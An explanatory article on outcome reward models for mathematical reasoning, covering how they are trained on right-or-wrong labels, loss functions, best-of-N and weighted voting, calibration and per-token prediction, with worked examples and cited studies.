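# Outcome reward models for reasoning: training on right-or-wrong labels and building them from step scores

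## What is an outcome reward model, and what is it used for?

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that takes a problem and a complete solution and returns one number, usually an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. A language model, called the generator, writes the solutions. To train an ORM, developers collect many of these solutions and label each one as a whole, right or wrong, without labeling its individual steps. Much of the research is on mathematics, where a program can assign the labels by comparing each final answer with a known one.

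Suppose a bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 3 bags of 10 rolls. How many rolls remain? A generator picks its words partly at random, so two runs on this problem can give two different solutions:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls baked | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls baked |
| Step 2 | 3 × 10 = 30 rolls sold | 10 rolls sold |
| Step 3 | 48 − 30 = 18 | 48 − 10 = 38 |
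| Final answer | 18 | 38 |
| Outcome label | 1 | 0 |
| Answer score | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The outcome label is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, judged here only by whether the final answer is 18. The answer score is used to rank complete solutions (the two scores in the table are made up). Training moves the scores towards the labels using cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. After training, the ORM can score solutions to problems without a known answer.

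The label depends only on the final answer. A third solution might claim that 4 × 12 = 46, that 3 × 10 = 28, and that 46 − 28 = 18. Its first two steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so it gets the label 1. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned that such solutions enter the training data as false positives in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper from which ORMs descend. A solution is sound only if every step is correct, which is a stricter requirement than having outcome label 1.

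### Choosing among sampled solutions

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which at the time often failed on grade-school word problems because one early mistake was usually enough to ruin a solution. They fine-tuned a generator on about 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict these labels. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This method is now usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. With it, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equate to a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, the method required generating 100 solutions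 per problem instead of one, and the verifier did not help when the training set was small.

If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of N samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. This is the highest accuracy an ORM can reach by choosing among the samples. With *p* = 0.1 and N = 20, a perfect ORM would reach 88%. Real ORMs fall short of this limit, and more samples do not always bring them closer. In the OpenAI experiments, accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-N picks the highest of many noisy scores, so drawing more samples makes it more likely that the winner is a wrong solution with a badly inflated score.

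Majority voting needs no learned scorer. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 samples per problem, the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, the set of word problems released by Cobbe and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification, which is that if the samples are independent and each is correct with probability above one half, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. In practice the correct answer only needs to be the most common one, which can happen well below one half. But if a wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra samples make failure more certain. A scorer can help in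 that case because it can pick out a correct solution even if the generator rarely produces one, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

Weighted voting combines the two. Write $a_i$ for the final answer of sample *i* and $s_i$ for its answer score. The rule returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a],$$

where the bracket is 1 if sample *i* ends in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. In words: add up the scores of all samples that share an answer, and take the answer with the largest total. Setting every $s_i$ to 1 gives back majority voting. Here are five samples for the bakery problem, again with invented scores:

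| Sample | Final answer | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.70 |

Majority voting returns 38, by three votes to two. Best-of-N also returns 38, because sample 1 has the highest single score. Weighted voting returns the correct answer, 18, because the scores for 18 add up to 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, while those for 38 add up to 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00. It is just as easy to invent scores for which only weighted voting fails, so experiments are needed to find out which rule is better.

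Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, ran all three rules on the same pools of 100 samples per problem. Their verifier was a small language model, which they fine-tuned on sampled solutions to 1,000 training questions. The generators were OpenAI models of that period, long since superseded. Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Generator | Majority voting | Highest verifier score | Weighted voting |
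|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

Weighted voting scored highest with every generator. With the strongest generator (bottom row), best-of-N, which relies on the verifier alone, scored 14 points below a plain vote. A plausible explanation is that once a generator is right most of the time, agreement among its samples carries more information than a weaker verifier's scores, and best-of-N ignores that agreement.

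The advantage of weighting looks smaller with better scorers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model both to generate and to score, and found that weighted voting had an error rate only about one percentage point lower than best-of-N. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried weighting with a strong scorer built on GPT-4 and saw no noticeable gain on harder competition problems. Cobbe and colleagues tried an intermediate rule in which only the top-scored samples vote, and found that the best number of voters was 3 to 5 out of 100, or about 30 out of 3,200. Best-of-Majority, a recent hybrid included in the survey by Liu and colleagues, restricts the choice to frequent answers with high scores.

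Any rule that counts votes needs final answers that a program can match exactly, such as integers. Plain best-of-N still works for a proof or an essay, where no two samples end in the same string.

### Training the generator with the score

Developers can also use an ORM's score to choose a generator's training data. In filtering, a developer samples many solutions, keeps the good ones, and fine-tunes the generator on them. If reference answers are available, the developer can select solutions by checking their answers against the references, as in the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an early method of this kind. An ORM can select solutions when there are no reference answers, and it can also rank solutions that would all pass that check. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the generator on the one with the highest ORM score for each problem, and repeated the cycle.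 But Liu and colleagues cite a finding that solutions polished by a stronger model can score higher yet be less useful to a small model than solutions closer to its own style.

Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly. The generator writes a solution of *T* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the answer score:

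$$r_t=0 \ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad r_T=s.$$

The training algorithm then adjusts the generator to make high-reward solutions more likely, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The reward doesn't show where a mistake occurred. In solution B above, the low score would count equally against the correct first step and the faulty second one, unless the algorithm has some other way to distinguish between them. Training also pushes the generator toward solutions that the ORM overrates, which is a more serious form of the problem that best-of-N had beyond 400 samples.

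### Checkers, step scorers and preference models

For many problems, a short program can check an answer by comparing it with a reference or, for code, by running tests. Reinforcement learning for reasoning now often takes its reward from such checkers, which Liu and colleagues describe as transparent and reliable but limited to tasks with a clear verification procedure. A checker needs the reference answer or tests every time it runs, while an ORM needs them only when its training labels are being made. An ORM can therefore score answers to new questions that have no reference, though it makes mistakes of its own. In most of the work described here, the ORM is in effect trained to predict the checker's verdicts without seeing the reference answer or tests.

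A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. On solution B, its step scores might be 0.98, 0.07 and 0.10, which would indicate that the first error is in step 2. To train such a model, Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Outcome labels for the same competition problems needed no human work because a program could check the final answers.

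The older and more familiar reward models, used to train chat assistants, learn from human preferences. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns a score *r* such that the probability of preferring response 1 over response 2 is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 mean the same as 105 and 103, and neither number gives the chance that a response is correct. If both responses are wrong, one is still labeled as preferred. An ORM learns from each solution separately, so its score of 0.22 for solution B depends only on that solution, and it can give low scores to every sample in a pool.

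A developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on such pairs with the preference loss. The resulting model can be confused with an ORM, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classifies it as technically a preference model, because the loss still compares two whole responses.

### The name, and two ways to get the score

Outcome reward models were in use before they had that name. Cobbe and colleagues called theirs verifiers and credited two closely related approaches: a concurrent system by Shen and colleagues, in which a single model both wrote and ranked solutions to word problems, and earlier work on collaborative storytelling that ranked samples by human preference. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the name "outcome-supervised RM (ORM)", alongside "process-supervised RM (PRM)", to compare the two kinds of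 labels. Later authors applied the name to earlier work; *V-STaR* (2024), for instance, attributes it to Cobbe and colleagues.

The term has since come to be used more broadly. Lambert prefers a narrow sense, in which an ORM makes a prediction at every token of the solution and the outcome label is copied onto each token, as in OpenAI's default 2021 verifier. Others use the term for any learned model that predicts whether a solution is correct. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) defines an ORM as predicting the probability that a completion leads to a correct answer, and *ScalePRM* (2025) applies the name to a language model that answers Yes or No when asked whether the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues use the broadest sense, which includes any score for a whole response, even one learned from human preferences. The middle sense is the most useful for reasoning problems.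 It covers any learned model that scores complete solutions and was trained on one correctness label per solution, whether it predicts at every token or only at the end.

An answer score can come from a model trained on outcome labels or from a PRM whose step scores are combined by an aggregation rule, a function that turns several numbers into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which for solution B gives 0.98 × 0.07 × 0.10 ≈ 0.007; taking the lowest would give 0.07. Either number can be used in best-of-N, weighted voting, filtering or reinforcement learning, just as an ORM's score would be. But an ORM's score estimates how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, while the product, if the PRM's labels mark correct steps, is meant as the probability that every step is correct. For the solution with two cancelling errors, an ORM that predicted its label perfectly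 would return 1, while the product of a perfect PRM's step scores would be 0.

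## How does cross-entropy turn right and wrong answers into a score?

The ORM is trained on labels of 0 and 1, but it can give the two bakery solutions scores of 0.91 and 0.22 because it uses logistic regression on top of a language model. The language model takes the problem and the solution and produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A small added layer multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and sums the results into the logit *w*, which can be any real number. The logistic function then turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1, $p=\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2.31 gives 0.91, and a logit of −1.27 gives 0.22.

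Some developers skip the added layer. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models to output the word "correct" or "incorrect" as an ordinary token. If *u* and *v* are the model's logits for these two tokens, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probability of "correct" is $e^u/(e^u+e^v)=\sigma(u-v)$, which is the same formula with $w=u-v$.

### The loss and its gradient

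Let *r* be the outcome label. The model gives probability *p* to the label 1 and 1 − *p* to the label 0, and a single expression covers both cases: $p^r(1-p)^{1-r}$. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model's parameters so that the labels in the training data come out as probable as possible. If the labels are independent given the solutions, their joint probability is the product of these expressions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimize. Each solution then contributes

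$$\ell=-\big[r\log p+(1-r)\log(1-p)\big],$$

with natural logarithms. This is the cross-entropy loss, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, gives as the training objective for ORMs. Only one of the two terms is ever non-zero. Solution A has label 1 and costs −log 0.91 = 0.094. Solution B has label 0 and costs −log 0.78 = 0.248. If the model had given solution B a score of 0.99, the cost would have been 4.6.

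Training changes the logit in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw}=\frac{p-r}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p)=p-r.$$

So the gradient is the prediction minus the label. For solution A it is −0.09, and a training step raises the logit slightly. For solution B it is 0.22, and a step lowers the logit by a bit more. The gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but it comes close to 1 whenever the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label, even if the label is wrong.

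### Why the score is a probability

Suppose ten solutions in the training data begin with the same words, and seven of them go on to reach the right answer. At the end of this shared opening, the model has to give one *p* for all ten, because it has read the same text each time. The average loss is

$$L(p)=-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p),$$

which equals 0.611 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.765 at *p* = 0.9. The gradients show why 0.7 is the best choice. The seven right solutions contribute *p* − 1 each and the three wrong ones contribute *p* each, for a total of 10*p* − 7, which is zero only at *p* = 0.7. If a fraction *q* of the labels are 1, the same calculation gives a minimum at *p* = *q*. In other words, the score with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of a correct answer, given what the model has read.

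Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state this result for partial solutions in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. An ideal classifier returns the expected reward when a particular model writes the rest of the solution. The 0.7 therefore depends on which model wrote the continuations. A stronger model might finish correctly nine times out of ten from the same opening.

A complete solution, by contrast, already contains its final answer, so its label is always the same and an ideal ORM would return only 0 or 1. Real ORMs return values in between because they can't separate every right solution from every wrong one. If the model can barely distinguish the solutions in a group and 91% of them are right, the loss is lowest when each gets a score of 0.91.

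The mix of right and wrong solutions in the training data also affects the scale. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time and a developer discards right solutions at random until half of the remaining solutions are wrong. The odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so an ideal model's logits all drop by log 9 ≈ 2.2, and a solution that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.5. The ranking stays the same, but the scores now understate the chance that the generator's solutions are right.

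### Squared error

Squared error, $(p-r)^2$, is an alternative to cross-entropy. If a label is 1 with probability *q*, the expected squared error is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is also lowest at *p* = *q*. For the ten solutions above, squared error averages 0.21 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.25 at *p* = 0.9. A loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability is a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this term for squared error.

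The two losses differ in how they get there. Passed through the logistic function, squared error has the gradient

$$\frac{d}{dw}(p-r)^2=2(p-r)\,p(1-p).$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so a model trained with squared error learns little from its most confident mistakes. If the model gives a wrong solution a logit of 4, which is a score of 0.982, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.982 and the squared-error gradient is 0.035, about 28 times smaller. At a logit of 8, the squared-error gradient is below 0.001.

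It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers with squared error by default and report that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. But they don't say whether they applied a logistic function before the loss. They call the verifier's output a probability, but when they describe the architecture, they mention only the logit of one reserved token, rescaled and shifted by two learned parameters. Without a logistic function, the squared-error gradient grows in proportion to the error instead of vanishing, so their comparison may not have tested this weakness.

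Wang and colleagues later chose cross-entropy, citing evidence from reinforcement learning that it leads to better decisions than squared error. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), which describes a code-writing system, instead trains a model to predict whether a program will pass its tests, using squared error on the output of a logistic function.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a different problem with squared error, which often pushed its verifier's predictions to the extremes. The verifier writes a rating *v* from 0 to 10. Its developers replaced squared error with a reward based on cross-entropy, $r\log\hat p+(1-r)\log(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p=0.1+0.08v$. This keeps $\hat p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the worst possible reward is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3 instead of minus infinity. With this formula, an answer with a 70% chance of being right should get a rating of 7.5, not 7. Squared error is also minimized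 at the true probability, so the drift to the extremes presumably came from the training process, not the optimum.

### Pairwise and listwise losses

Cross-entropy looks at one solution at a time. The preference loss compares two, here a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, with logits $w_+$ and $w_-$:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(w_+-w_-).$$

The pairwise loss is also called the Bradley-Terry loss. Its gradient with respect to the correct solution's logit is $-(1-\sigma(w_+-w_-))$, and the gradient for the incorrect solution's logit is the same size with the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the correct solution's logit up and the incorrect one's down.

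What the pairwise loss can and can't learn follows from a short calculation. Suppose that two solutions have probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of being right, and that exactly one of them is. The chance that it is the first is

$$\frac{q_1(1-q_2)}{q_1(1-q_2)+q_2(1-q_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}\right).$$

An ideal pairwise model therefore learns the same logits as an ideal cross-entropy model, except that it can add any constant to all the logits for a given problem. For example, one problem might have two solutions with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being correct, and another might have two with chances of 0.5 and 0.1. The gap between the logits is 2.2 in both cases, so the model can give both pairs the same scores without raising the pairwise loss, even though the better solution is probably right in the first case and has only an even chance in the second.

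The unknown constant can change the result of weighted voting, but not of best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. In the five-sample bakery example, the correct answer 18 won by 1.50 to 1.00. Adding 1 to every score makes 38 win by 4.00 to 3.50, because 38 has three votes and 18 has two. A developer therefore has to turn pairwise scores into sensible weights before using them in a weighted vote.

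In the listwise version, the model scores several solutions to a problem together. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on six solutions per problem. If *k* of them are right, the loss is the pairwise loss averaged over all *k*(6 − *k*) pairs of a right and a wrong solution. With three right and three wrong, there are nine pairs, and treating them separately would mean running the model on 18 solutions instead of six. In both the pairwise and listwise versions, a problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong provides no pairs and contributes nothing to training. A model trained with cross-entropy can still learn from such a problem, although it may learn mostly that the problem is easy or hard.

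### Learning difficulty instead of correctness

The main weakness of cross-entropy for choosing among answers is that a model can lower it just by recognizing which problems are easy. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 90% of samples right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A model could ignore the solutions and return 0.9 for every easy problem and 0.1 for every hard one. The table compares this model with one that always returns 0.5 and with a perfect one. For best-of-8, ties are broken at random.

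| Scorer | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Each problem's pass rate | 0.325 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 78% |

Learning the pass rates removes more than half of the cross-entropy loss but doesn't improve selection. The pairwise loss doesn't change, because all solutions to a problem still have the same score. A developer who watched only the cross-entropy curve would think the model was learning to check solutions.

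The model can only reduce the remaining loss of 0.325 by learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem, so cross-entropy still trains it to do something useful. The shortcut would not matter with unlimited data and a large enough model, but with limited data the model may spend much of its training learning a quantity that best-of-N can't use.

### Which loss picks better answers?

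*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models, compares loss functions for reward models fairly directly. It reports results for reward models trained on about 356,000 problems with six solutions each, measured by how often the highest-scored of eight samples was right, averaged over seven test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the listwise loss reached 67.4%, the pairwise loss 67.3%, and cross-entropy and squared error both between 66.7% and 67.0%. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the listwise loss reached 69.5% and cross-entropy 68.7%.

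These differences are small. Majority voting on the same samples scored 65.0%, and a perfect scorer would have reached 77.2%. Starting the 7-billion-parameter reward model from a different language model lowered the score by about half a point, as much as switching to cross-entropy did. The training data may also have helped cross-entropy, because the developers balanced right and wrong solutions and dropped problems where all solutions had the same label, which removes much of the information about difficulty. The gap might be wider on raw samples.

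The losses differed more clearly in training time. The pairwise loss took 3.7 times as long as the listwise one for almost the same accuracy. Cross-entropy took 3.8 times as much computing as the listwise loss, which *AceMath* attributes to a dataset built for the listwise loss, with six responses per problem. Cross-entropy needs only one pass per solution, so a different implementation could presumably avoid most of the extra computing.

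Wang and colleagues found the opposite order, with cross-entropy ahead of the pairwise loss. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter scorers on data from the same collection, one with each loss, and used each to weight the votes of 256 samples per problem. They tested on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions. Accuracy was 43.2% with the cross-entropy scorer, 40.6% with the pairwise scorer, and 39.7% with a plain majority vote. When the scorers also chose between partial solutions during generation, accuracy was 45.7% with the cross-entropy scorer and 42.3% with the pairwise scorer.

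The two scorers differed in more than their loss, though. The cross-entropy scorer learned from up to 56 labeled continuations per problem, and the pairwise scorer from at most four pairs. The cross-entropy scorer also had a loss at every token and a third class for solutions that ran out of space. The difference of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about three of the 120 problems. On the 2024 AIME, the pairwise scorer did better with weighted voting, 72.0% to 69.6%.

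The two results are compatible. *AceMath* tested best-of-N, where only the order of the scores within a problem matters, and Wang and colleagues tested weighted voting, where the size of the scores matters too. The results fit what we would expect from the mathematics, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence for that explanation.

Two further comparisons have limited relevance here. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that the Bradley-Terry loss gives the best ORM, but it does so while discussing pairwise losses, such as hinge and margin-based ones, rather than comparing them with cross-entropy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared classification with Bradley-Terry and found that classification generally did better in best-of-N, but the task was to predict preferences, where there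 is no fact about whether a single response is correct.

### Declining to answer

If a score means the same thing for every problem, a system can use it to decide when not to answer. Best-of-N on its own always returns a sample, even if all N are poor. The system can instead set a threshold, return the best sample if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise pass the problem to a person or a larger model.

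Uesato and colleagues tested this on grade-school word problems. They picked one of 96 samples for each problem, then withheld the answers with the lowest scores. With no answers withheld, 14.1% of final answers were wrong. Withholding 30% of the answers reduced the error rate among the rest to 2.7%, and withholding half reduced it to 1.5%. These scores came from a PRM, but an ORM also reduced the error rate about fivefold when 30% of answers were withheld.

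Out of 100 problems, the system originally got about 14 wrong. Withholding 30 answers leaves 70, of which about 2 are wrong, so the withheld answers included about 12 wrong ones and 18 right ones. This trade-off suits a tutoring program that can send a student to a teacher, but not a setting where a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one.

With a generator trained only on whether its final answers were right, withholding 30% of answers cut the error rate threefold instead of fivefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their reward models' confidence depends partly on the steps and is less reliable when right answers often come with faulty steps, but they say the effect needs more study.

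Scores from a pairwise model are harder to use in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts them into probabilities. A simple one is $\sigma(as+b)$, where *s* is the pairwise score and a developer fits *a* and *b* by cross-entropy on labeled answers. But the pairwise loss stays the same if all the scores for one problem shift by the same constant. That constant can differ from problem to problem, and a single value of *b* can't correct them all. The layer works only to the extent that the constants happen to be similar.

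### Calibration

Withholding a fixed share of answers requires only that better answers get higher scores, even across different problems. Setting a threshold in advance, such as "answer only if the chance of being right is at least 90%", requires calibrated scores, meaning that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Minimizing cross-entropy produces calibrated scores in the ideal case, but a model trained on finite data can overfit and become too confident. Scores can also lose their calibration when the answers come from a new generator or the problems are of a new kind.

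The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b-\text{fraction correct}_b\big|.$$

If a bin has an average score of 0.85 and 75% of its answers are right, its gap is 0.10. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation* notes that ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of PRMs, points out a more serious problem, which is that a model can get an ECE of zero by always returning the dataset's average accuracy.

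Calibration is thus different from discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. All three scorers in the table above have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores (average squared errors) are 0.25 for the constant 0.5, 0.09 for the pass rates, and 0 for the perfect scorer.

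*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested small classifiers that predict correctness from a reasoning model's hidden states. On the kind of problem they were trained on, their ECE was below 0.1, so their scores were off by less than ten percentage points on average. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Theirs was above 0.7, and guessing would give 0.5. But the scorer that uses only pass rates would have an AUC of 0.90 on its mix of easy and hard problems. An AUC over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a scorer would choose among several answers to one problem.

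An ORM that is well calibrated on ordinary samples can be miscalibrated on the answers that best-of-N returns. Suppose it gives a score of 0.91 to 90 samples of an easy problem, 86 of them right, and to 10 samples of a hard problem, 5 of them right. The score is perfectly calibrated because 91 of the 100 samples are right. But best-of-N returns one answer per problem. If it picks at random among these top-scored samples, it is right 96% of the time on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, or 73% on average. Accuracy falls because the hard problem accounts for half of the returned answers but only a tenth of the high-scoring samples. A developer setting a threshold should therefore measure accuracy on the answers the system would return.

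## Should the model predict correctness at every token or only at the end?

A language model produces a hidden state at every token, based only on the text up to that point. The logistic layer can therefore produce 100 probabilities for a 100-token solution with little more computation than it needs for one. A developer has to choose which of these predictions to include in the training loss and which to use for the answer score. Cobbe and colleagues compared two ways of placing the loss in 2021, and later ORMs mostly use variations of their method.

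### The 2021 recipe

The OpenAI team first fine-tuned a generator on the GSM8K training problems for two epochs (passes through the data). Longer training kept improving the generator's single best guess, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell because its samples became too alike. The team stopped early because a verifier needs varied solutions to learn from and choose among.

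They then sampled and labelled 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in total, and trained the verifier on them for one epoch. The verifier started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They kept the two models separate so that the generator would not overfit.

The verifier adds only two parameters, which scale and shift the logit of its reserved token. The logits for all other tokens remain free to predict the next word, and the team kept training them to do so by adding the ordinary language-modelling loss to the verifier's loss with equal weight. They also repeated the original training text about 100 times to match the volume of sampled solutions.

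Neither loss covers the question's tokens. All 100 samples for a problem share that text, so a prediction made there could reflect only how hard the problem is.

### What the ablations found

Cobbe and colleagues compared their default verifier, which predicts the outcome label after every solution token, with one that predicts it only once, at the end of the solution. The per-token verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate and was still improving late in training, whereas the whole-solution verifier soon began to overfit.

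"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" suggests that the whole-solution verifier may have memorized answers. All the right solutions to a training problem end in the same number, so a model can lower its training loss by memorizing the 7,500 answers, which don't help with new problems. With a per-token loss, the model makes most of its predictions before the final answer appears, so it has to rely on something else. Memorization would also explain the paper's finding that verifiers don't help when the training set is small, since a few answers are easier to memorize than many.

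Dropout weakens the case for per-token prediction. It randomly switches off part of the network, here 20%, at each training step, which makes memorizing harder. With dropout, the whole-solution verifier improved enough to reach about the same accuracy as the per-token verifier. The per-token verifier gained only a little, even with batches four times as large. So the original advantage of per-token prediction may have been mostly protection against overfitting, which developers can get in other ways. This evidence comes from one set of learning curves for GPT-3 models on one dataset.

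The added language-modelling loss helped throughout. Cobbe and colleagues think a model that better understands how solutions are written can better tell them apart.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the paper suggests that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a large generator writes more correct solutions, so even a random choice among them would be right more often.

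### Why a copied label teaches value

The first line of solution B has the label 0 even though 4 × 12 is 48, while the same line in solution A has the label 1. As with the ten solutions that shared an opening, the best prediction is the fraction of solutions beginning with this line that end correctly. This fraction estimates the *value* of the partial solution, which is the probability that the generator reaches the correct final answer from there.

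Suppose that after step 1 the generator takes solution A's second step 72.5% of the time and solution B's the rest of the time. With invented values for what happens next, an ideal per-token model would return:

| Text read so far | Value | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step 1, shared by A and B | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| A up to step 2 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| B up to step 2 | 0.04 | 0.168 |
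| All of A | 1 | 0 |
| All of B | 0 | 0 |

The value before a step is the average of the values after it, weighted by how often the generator takes each path: 0.725 × 0.95 + 0.275 × 0.04 ≈ 0.70. The prediction therefore moves when the generator does something that changes its chance of reaching a correct answer. Here it falls from 0.70 to 0.04 at the faulty step, although no one labelled that step. As the last column shows, a per-token training loss never gets close to zero, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty how an unfinished solution will turn out.

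Copying the label to every token adds intermediate predictions that a developer can inspect or act on, but no new information about correctness, because there is still one label per solution. Cobbe and colleagues coloured the text of five hand-picked solutions by the verifier's score. In one, the score started out uncertain and then rose. In another, the score declined gradually, and the verifier rejected the solution after the text gave a total of $64 instead of $88.

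Acting on intermediate predictions has had mixed results. When Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose among candidates after each step, the final-answer error rate was one to two percentage points higher than when they ranked complete solutions. Wang and colleagues, whose 2025 scorer also had a loss at every token, gained 2.5 points by choosing between partial solutions during generation.

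The way a developer averages the loss affects what the model learns about unfinished solutions. Lambert writes the per-token loss for a solution of *T* tokens as

$$\ell=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r\log p_t+(1-r)\log(1-p_t)\big],$$

so that every solution has the same total weight. His sample code instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long solutions more weight. Suppose that ten solutions share an opening, and that the seven right ones have 100 tokens each and the three wrong ones have 150. Averaging over all tokens makes 0.7 the best prediction for the opening. With the formula, each right solution has weight 1/100 there and each wrong one 1/150, so the best prediction is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.02) ≈ 0.78, which is too high. The two versions agree on complete solutions, where an ideal model knows the label.

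Reinforcement learning algorithms often train a *value function* alongside the generator, and a per-token ORM closely resembles one. Lambert distinguishes them partly by their training data. An ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value function learns from the current generator's output as training changes it. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, they have the same target as long as the generator stays fixed. After the generator improves, the ORM's intermediate predictions still describe the old version.

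### Other places to put the loss

Uesato and colleagues put the loss on the word "correct" or "incorrect" at the end of each step, and they label every step with the outcome of the whole solution. This also teaches the model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, but only at the end of each step instead of at every token. They trained on 96 samples per problem with 10% dropout. When they had a fine-tuned generator, they initialized the reward model from its parameters.

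In 2023, Lightman and colleagues built OpenAI's next ORM and returned to predicting correctness at every token. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, trained for one epoch, and used the prediction at the final token as the answer score. Unlike the 2021 team, they used neither dropout nor the language-modelling loss, and they found that most other settings made little difference. They started from GPT-4 models that had already been trained on about 1.5 billion extra tokens of mathematical text, which may have made the language-modelling loss less useful. They also didn't rebalance the generator's mix of right and wrong solutions, which avoided the shift in scores that rebalancing causes.

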